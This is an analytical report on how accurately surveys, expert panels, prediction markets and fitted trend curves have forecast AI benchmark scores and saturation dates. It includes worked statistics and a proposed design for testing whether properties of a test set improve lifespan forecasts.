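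The participants' written reasons suggest why Cybench surprised them. Some did not extend the existing trend and thought the tasks sounded hard. Others expected developers to avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest that a model could help with cyberattacks. Participants overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, reasoning that many developers were optimising for the test and that scores rise fast in the middle of their range. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and suspects that the overestimate was partly due to chance.

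The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because it happened to fall between the medians of two groups that were both wrong. The median was about 30% below the result among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The overshoot may come partly from the starting score of 24%, which was OpenAI's own figure for o3. Epoch AI's best measurement of the same model was 18.7%, and the survey used Epoch AI's measurements for the final result.

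The Epoch AI staff member who wrote the review had also overestimated progress. In May 2025 he expected models to score clearly above 50% on FrontierMath by December, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast because only a quarter of the problems are at research level. He later blamed his error on reacting too strongly to o3's jump and on assuming that models would solve the easier tiers before the harder ones, when they can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument.

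Participants could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average, 81% of these ranges did, varying from 70% to 87% by benchmark. That is almost ideal, but it rests on only five results. The 146 ranges given for SWE-bench Verified, for example, were all checked against the same result.

Some forecasters expected too much progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two staff members who placed 16th and 41st out of 413 did worst on RE-Bench, where they predicted a higher score than models reached. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that actual progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario. A builder can therefore get forecasts that are too slow or too fast, depending on whom they ask.

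Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular survey since June 2025, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Its 339 experts include highly cited AI researchers, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. One of the first questions was about the best score on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, where the record in Epoch AI's tests was then 19%.

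| End of | Experts' median | Public's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% |

The result for 2025 was 40.7%, so the experts' forecast was almost ten points too low with only about half a year to go. The AI Digest participants were nearly exactly right with a whole year to go. They may have known more about AI, but they also started from a higher score, 24%. The two groups expected fairly similar gains, 16 points for the AI Digest participants and 12 for the experts. A forecast of a benchmark score can therefore depend heavily on which tester's figure the organisers show with the question.

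The experts appear to have forecast far too little progress by 2030. Only 23% of them expected a score of 90% or more by then, yet GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the harder Tier 4 in September 2026. It would be surprising if the same model scored below 75% on the easier tiers.

Murphy and colleagues quote the panel's reasons. Pessimists argued that good mathematical training data is scarce, that advanced mathematics needs a creativity language models lack, and that the fastest progress was over. Optimists pointed out that programs can check the answers, and several compared FrontierMath with earlier tests. One noted that scores on MATH had risen from 7% to 90% in three years and thought FrontierMath scores could rise similarly, to 70% or 80% by 2028. Even that forecast was probably too slow, but the record of earlier benchmarks was a better guide than arguments about what mathematics requires.

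The panel's forecasts for other tests have also been too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

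The section where models made five years of expected progress in a few weeks had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. The previous leaders had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. A score of 33% on 15 problems has a standard error of 12 points. The experts underestimated how far chance can move a score on such a short test, and they probably underestimated progress too.

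For ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters at predicting events, the panel predicted a date instead of a score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the median year in which each group expected AI to win: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up. If so, even the superforecasters' median, the earliest of the three, was about two years too late.

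Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*, saying it has not found AI equal to its forecasters in its own small sample of client work. Superforecasters had raised objections before the result was known. The human score dates from a single exercise in 2024, while developers can enter new AI systems every two weeks, so one of them might eventually beat it by luck. The same problem affects any benchmark lifespan that ends when the best score first passes a threshold, because more attempts bring that date forward even if models do not improve.

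### Forecasts for 2026

Most questions about 2026 are still open in early December, but models have already exceeded some of the forecasts. In April and May, the expert panel predicted the longest METR time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

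Forecasters were most clearly wrong about Tier 4 of FrontierMath. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* let traders bet on the highest score reported by the end of 2026. In February, they gave a score of 90% or more a 4% chance, and their median forecast was about 64%. Seven months later, OpenAI reported a score of 98%.

However, the traders were predicting scores on an earlier version of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Even a perfect solver might have scored only 62% on the old Tier 4, so the traders' estimate may have been close to the highest possible score, though they could not have known this.

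Changes to benchmarks and testing methods are a common problem for forecasters. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) started as an attempt to forecast AI milestones but became an audit of the data, because new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the same scale and testers had changed their methods. OSWorld's builders changed most of its tasks in July 2025, in the middle of the period that AI Digest's participants were forecasting.

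A different Manifold market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, was much more accurate, and its question is almost exactly the one a benchmark builder wants answered. In a copy from July 2025, traders considered 2026 the most likely year, at 41%, and put the chance that models would reach 80% by the end of that year at about 57%. GPT-6 Astra's score on the hardest tier suggests that 2026 was right. The expert panel answered its own FrontierMath question in the same summer and expected a score of only 55% by the end of 2027. The market had looser rules about how a model could reach its score, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

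### What the builders and reviewers expected

People who build or review a benchmark have not reliably predicted how long it will last, even though they know its items better than forecasters do. When MATH came out in 2021, its builders noted that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and said that substantial progress would need better algorithms if the trend continued. Someone told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Fifteen months later, the best score was 50.3%.

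The MATH paper may have been right that progress would require better methods, not only larger models. Minerva's gains did not come from size alone, since it was also trained on a large amount of mathematical text and wrote out its reasoning in steps. But readers could easily take the paper's claim as a prediction that MATH would last, and the paper did not estimate how soon someone would find better methods.

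The mathematician Terence Tao reviewed some of FrontierMath's hardest problems before the benchmark's release in November 2024 and expected that AI would not be able to solve them for at least several years. The best score rose from 2% to about 24% within two months. Twenty-two months after the release, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a tier of even harder problems that Epoch AI had added later, so Tao's estimate was too long.

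Epoch AI later tried a more concrete method in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, which counts the problems that any model had solved at least once. These made up 57% of the benchmark, although the best single run had scored only 29%. The reasoning is that the next model may reliably solve problems that some model already solves occasionally. The best score rose to 40.7% by the end of the year.

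The number of tasks that at least one model has solved is a useful warning that scores will soon rise, but it is not an upper limit on those scores. At the end of 2025, the models tested by Epoch AI had together solved 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the best single score was 80.9%. Six months later, one model scored above 95%.

Despite its name, Humanity's Last Exam predicted in early 2025 that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year. The best score was about 40% after a year and 65% by June 2026, so this forecast was at most a few months early. A rise from 10% to 50% in a year is typical of other benchmarks, so the builders might have reached a similar forecast from the pace of progress on earlier tests, without considering the questions.

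### Predicting the pace and predicting the order

Forecasting a benchmark's lifespan well takes two skills. Forecasters must judge how fast AI will improve in general, which affects every benchmark, and which benchmarks will outlast the rest. A builder choosing between two designs needs the second skill.

Forecasters seem to have improved at predicting how much scores will rise. In the 2021 contest, they predicted gains of 0.7 log-odds on MATH and 0.5 on MMLU, about a quarter and a half of the actual gains of 2.6 and 1.0. The table below shows the same calculation for the 2025 survey, starting from the scores after o3. It leaves out RE-Bench, which has no percentage score.

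| Benchmark | Predicted gain in log-odds | Actual gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| Cybench | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| FrontierMath | 0.75 | 0.78 |

On average, the participants predicted 80% of the gain. Someone who underestimated progress by the same proportion would expect a benchmark that will last two years to last two and a half.

To test the second skill, one can rank the benchmarks by forecast and by result, then compare the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation:

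$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between a benchmark's two ranks and $n$ is the number of benchmarks. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical.

The forecasters' ranking of the four benchmarks by final score had a correlation of 0.8 with the actual ranking. They expected SWE-bench Verified to score highest and Cybench second, but Cybench scored slightly higher. They had the other two in the right order. The correlation for the 2021 contest was also 0.8, because MMLU unexpectedly overtook the robustness test. A random order would do at least this well one time in six, so the chance of this happening in both contests is 1 in 36.

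This correlation may not reflect skill, because final scores depend heavily on starting scores. In the 2025 survey, the forecasts put the benchmarks in the same order as their starting scores. Someone who assumed that this order would hold would have got the same correlation without knowing anything else about the tests.

Ranking by the gain in log-odds removes this advantage and gives a correlation of 0.6, which a random order would match or beat about one time in five. Many participants answered before they could have known about o3, and if the calculation starts from the scores before that model, the correlation falls to 0.2. The forecasters correctly expected OSWorld and Cybench to rise faster than SWE-bench Verified, if its rise is measured from its score after o3. But four benchmarks are too few to tell this from luck, since even a perfect ranking would happen by chance one time in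 24.

Other resolved forecasts add little evidence that people can pick out the more durable of two benchmarks. The tournament's probabilities show how surprised people were by each result, but not which benchmark they expected to last longer, and the expert panel has usually asked about one benchmark at a time. The evidence therefore rests on eight cases, and in at least four of them the starting scores would have predicted the outcome just as well.

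### Better forecasters or easier questions

Shorter forecasting periods can't fully explain why forecasts have improved since 2021. The first round of Steinhardt's contest covered just over ten months and the AI Digest survey covered about a year, yet the contest forecasts were much worse. The expert panel missed FrontierMath's 2025 score over an even shorter period.

However, Hypermind's participants were general forecasters, while most of AI Digest's had worked or studied in AI and expected rapid progress. Steinhardt's second round also suggests that the choice of group matters, because Metaculus and Hypermind answered the same MMLU question in the same summer and only Metaculus did well.

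Forecast accuracy also seems to depend on whether scores have just jumped. The 2021 forecasts for MATH came before Minerva, and the lowest forecasts for FrontierMath came before o3. People who answered after those jumps were closer, though some overreacted. Forecasters could therefore look skilled one year and poor the next without any change in their ability. The pattern doesn't always hold, since traders still badly underestimated scores on Tier 4 in early 2026, long after reasoning models had arrived.

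Benchmark builders usually need forecasts for two or more years ahead, and forecasts over that range have been less accurate. Those made in 2021 for MATH in 2025 were three years too slow, and the panel's forecasts for FrontierMath in 2030 seem likely to be wrong by about as much. The only clear success among these longer forecasts is the market on the year of an 80% score, which covered just one question.

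A better test would be to ask the same forecasters every year when a model will first score 90% on each of 20 new benchmarks. The organisers would record each benchmark's starting score and decide in advance which version to use and who will run it. With 20 benchmarks, a rank correlation above about 0.45 between the predicted and actual dates would be statistically significant, and the organisers could check whether the forecasters did better than a ranking by starting score.

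## Forecasts made by extending trend curves

A benchmark builder can also forecast a lifespan by fitting a curve to past scores and extending it until it reaches 90%. In one well-documented set of these forecasts, from February 2025, the date for one test was right to within about a month, but most of the others were at least ten months too late. The method is least reliable when a benchmark is new and very hard, because one or two lucky answers can move the forecast by years.

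### From past scores to a date

The simplest version of the method has three steps:

1. Keep only the record scores, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten.
2. Fit a logistic curve to them, with the date on the horizontal axis.
3. Find the date when the curve passes 90%.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) call this a one-step approach. Their two-step approach first extends a measure of general capability, $z$, and then converts it into a benchmark score, $s$:

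$$z = a + bt, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(kz+m)}}$$

Here $t$ is the release date, and the researchers estimate the constants $a$, $b$, $k$ and $m$ from the data. They fit the straight line only to the record-setting models, but they fit the S-curve to all models because they expect capability to relate to score in the same way for weak and strong models.

They tried two measures of capability. One was the first principal component of the models' scores on several benchmarks. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings have no maximum, but they are meaningful only relative to the other models in the same pool.

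Two models from their data illustrate the method. GPT-4 Turbo, which they date to November 2023, had a rating of 1256 and solved 17.1% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a rating of 1335 and solved 34.2%. Ratings rose by about 71 points a year, and each point added about 0.0117 to the log-odds of the score. Extending both trends gives a rating of about 1409 and a score of about 55% in January 2026, and a score of 90% in May 2028. The full calculation, with more models, gives a score of 54% in January 2026 and 90% in January 2028.

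Pimpale and colleagues used bootstrapping to show the uncertainty. They drew 10,000 random samples from their data, allowing repeats, and refitted the curves to each one. The spread of the resulting dates gives a 95% interval.

### Testing the method on past data

Pimpale and colleagues backtested their methods by making forecasts from old data and comparing them with known later results. They used 38 models and six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. They split the models into four groups by release date, fitted the curves to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on.

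The table shows the root-mean-square error for record-setting models, in percentage points. This is a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

| Starting information | One step | Two steps, with Elo | Two steps, with principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Combining the release date with the principal component worked best. For their real forecasts, the researchers combined the release date with Elo, because almost every frontier model has an Elo rating. Developers often keep training compute secret. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed models it examined, including all those from 2026.

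The backtest is weak evidence that the method can predict lifespans. Some of the forecasts covered just two months. None of the 38 models scored above 87% on any of the six benchmarks, so the backtest never included a 90% crossing. It also lacks a simple baseline, such as assuming that scores will not change. That assumption might have done well on GPQA, where all the models scored between 23% and 38%.

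### The forecasts for January 2026

An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made separate forecasts for simple scaffolds and the best available ones.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Forecast for January 2026 | Actual score | Actual minus forecast |
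|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Simple | 54% | 76.8% | +23 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best available | 87% | 80.9% | −6 points |
| Cybench | Best available | 66% | 82% | +16 points |
| RE-Bench | Little optimisation | 0.73 | 1.13 | +0.40 |

Three of the actual scores are end-of-2025 results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. For the simple scaffold, Willison's (2026) *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* lists 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent, which lets a model type commands and little else. The two simple scaffolds differ, and Pimpale and colleagues' version stopped after 50 messages, so the setup may explain part of the 23-point gap. But the forecast was clearly too low, because SWE-bench's website reports 65% for mini-SWE-agent in July 2025, six months before the date the forecast was for.

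The other two low forecasts were also real misses. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so a score of 82% has a sampling error of about six points, but the forecast was 16 points too low. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks. Even if the model had scored zero on the other two, its average would have been 0.81, still above the forecast.

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when scores would pass certain thresholds, which is closer to predicting a lifespan:

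| Threshold | Forecast date | 95% interval | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, best scaffold | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | By April 2026 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | January 2028 | Not stated | By September 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench, best scaffold | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | Probably February 2026 |
| Human expert score (1.0) on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | Probably by the end of 2025 |

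The first forecast was very good. An April leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%, which also puts the benchmark's lifespan at 20 months or less under the 90% definition. But the forecast involved some luck, since Anthropic had not yet made the model generally available and the next model on the list scored 85%.

The simple-scaffold forecast was at least 16 months too late. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent on 1 September 2026.

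On Cybench, scores crossed 90% about ten months earlier than forecast, outside the forecast interval. The web page *Cybench* lists a perfect score for Claude Opus 4.6 on the 35 tasks that Anthropic runs, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model dates from February. Those 35 tasks are 87.5% of the full 40, so the model would also have had to solve at least one of the other five to reach 90%.

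The date forecast for RE-Bench was about a year too late. The actual date fell inside the forecast interval, but an interval of almost eight years is of little use to someone planning a benchmark.

### Curves and people on the same benchmarks

The AI Digest survey covered three of the same scores. The curves' forecasts of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench were slightly closer than the human medians of 88% and 62%. On RE-Bench, the human median of 1.1 was much closer than the curve's 0.73. This last comparison puts the curve at a small disadvantage, because it used scores from agents that METR had made little effort to optimise, while survey respondents were asked to forecast the best score.

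Three benchmarks are too few to show whether trend curves or people produce more accurate forecasts. Both overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on Cybench. *AI 2027* also overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 85% by mid-2025 when the actual figure was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

Fitting a curve still requires judgement. Using the best available scaffold instead of a simple one changed the SWE-bench Verified forecast by 33 points, while the forecast based on the better scaffold differed from the median human forecast by one point.

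A curve at least keeps forecasts within a stated limit. Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling of their RE-Bench curve at 1.67. Epoch AI found that some participants had predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximums for the benchmark's seven tasks.

### Why early curves are fragile

Suppose a new benchmark has 200 items. The best model gets two right at launch (1%), and a year later the best model gets ten right (5%). If scores follow a logistic curve, they are rising by 1.65 log-odds a year and will reach 90% after another 3.1 years. The table shows how this forecast changes if the first model gets a slightly different number right and the second score remains 5%.

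| Items right at launch | First score | Log-odds gained per year | Further years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.35 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.65 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.24 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.95 | 5.4 |

A difference of three correct answers moves the forecast date by more than three years. Chance often produces differences this small, since a model with a true score of 1% would get one, three or four items right more than half the time. It would get none right about 13% of the time, and the log-odds of a zero score are undefined.

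The problem shrinks as scores rise. If the same benchmark has gone from 30% to 69% in a year, the curve reaches 90% about ten months later. A typical chance error of about three points in the first score would move that date by only about a month.

The forecast also depends on the assumed ceiling. With the original scores of 1% and 5%, the predicted wait for a score of 90% is 3.1 years if models can reach 100%, 3.5 years if they can reach 95%, and 4.0 years if they can reach 92%. Forecasters can't tell from early scores which ceiling is right, because the curves for 100% and 92% are almost identical at the start, with both at 2.3% six months after launch.

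Lowering the assumed ceiling to allow for faulty items can also make a forecast wrong. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100% for SWE-bench Verified, while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5% to 10% of the items are faulty. A forecaster who had set the ceiling at 90% would have predicted that no model would ever score above 90%.

### When a new training method breaks the trend

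Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might underestimate how fast scores would rise, because most of their data came from before reasoning models. In the two-model example above, scores rose by about 0.8 log-odds a year. They rose by about 1.9 log-odds in the roughly one year between o1 (34.2%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (76.8%).

A break in the trend can more than halve a benchmark's predicted lifespan. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

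A more flexible curve can describe the break after it has happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve on four measures of capability, mainly by how well each predicted the following six months. On three measures, one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest worked best. Reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

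But this solution depends on hindsight. In August 2024, a forecaster could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI did not release the first ones until September.

Forecasters could instead watch for a break in the trend and update quickly. In simulations, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. However, their method also detected a speed-up in 38% of simulations that had none, so a builder who revised a forecast after every detection would often be wrong.

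Forecasters can also predict a slowdown too early. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted several curves to METR's time horizons and found that an S-curve matched the data best, which implied that progress would soon level off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model exceeded the predicted plateau. The researchers had judged the S-curve on the same data they used to fit it, which is a much easier test than predicting new results.

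A change in how models are tested can look like a change in their ability. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified scaffold in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so it retested key models. Fitting one curve to the old and new results would have overstated AI progress. After METR revised its time-horizon tasks, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* compared seven models on both versions. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39.

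### What a builder knows on publication day

A one-step curve needs scores from several dates, which a new benchmark doesn't have. The two-step approach partly solves this problem, because a builder can run a dozen older models with known capability ratings on the new test and fit the S-curve without waiting for newer models.

Extending a trend curve works poorly on very hard benchmarks, because older models all score near zero and their scores don't show the curve's slope. Yet these are the benchmarks that builders most hope will last. The builder also has to guess the curve's ceiling and how fast AI will improve over the next few years.

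Some properties of the test set could improve these guesses. Experts could check a sample of its answers to estimate the ceiling, and the time people take to complete the tasks would help to estimate the slope. Other properties, such as secrecy or answer format, might also help, but only if they improve on a forecast that already uses the starting score.

Nobody appears to have added properties of the test set to a trend curve. Akhtar and colleagues related such properties to saturation, but only at one point in time. Pimpale and colleagues modelled how scores rise without using these properties. Ho and colleagues estimated each benchmark's difficulty and slope from its scores alone.

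### A test of whether test-set properties help

A fair test would compare two forecasts for benchmarks that neither had used:

1. Choose a past date, such as 1 January 2024, and list every benchmark published in the following year, whether or not it became popular. Leave out close relatives of older benchmarks.
2. For each one, make a basic forecast from its first score and the pace of progress on older benchmarks.
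3. Make a second forecast that also uses its size, secrecy, answer format, checkability, spread of difficulty, authorship and kind of task.
4. Compare both forecasts with what happened, then repeat the test for later years.

Both forecasts must use only what was known on publication day. They should also give a probability for each possible lifespan instead of a single date, so that unfinished benchmarks can count. A suitable score is

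$$\sum_{\text{reached }90\%} \ln f_i(t_i) \;+\; \sum_{\text{not yet}} \ln S_i(a_i)$$

where $f_i(t_i)$ is the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual lifespan of benchmark $i$, and $S_i(a_i)$ is the probability it gave to the benchmark lasting beyond its present age. Higher scores are better. If a benchmark is still unsaturated after 18 months, a forecast that gave this a 70% chance gets −0.36, and one that gave it a 20% chance gets −1.61. The properties are useful if the second forecast scores consistently higher.

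The test would need many benchmarks. Suppose that, after accounting for the first score, the natural logarithm of the lifespan has a standard deviation of 0.5, so lifespans commonly differ from the forecast by a factor of about 1.6. If half the benchmarks have a property that makes them last 50% longer, researchers would need about 48 finished benchmarks for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the property adds only 25%, they would need about 160. The real numbers would be higher because these figures assume that lifespans are independent. The 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used would be too few to detect even the larger effect reliably.
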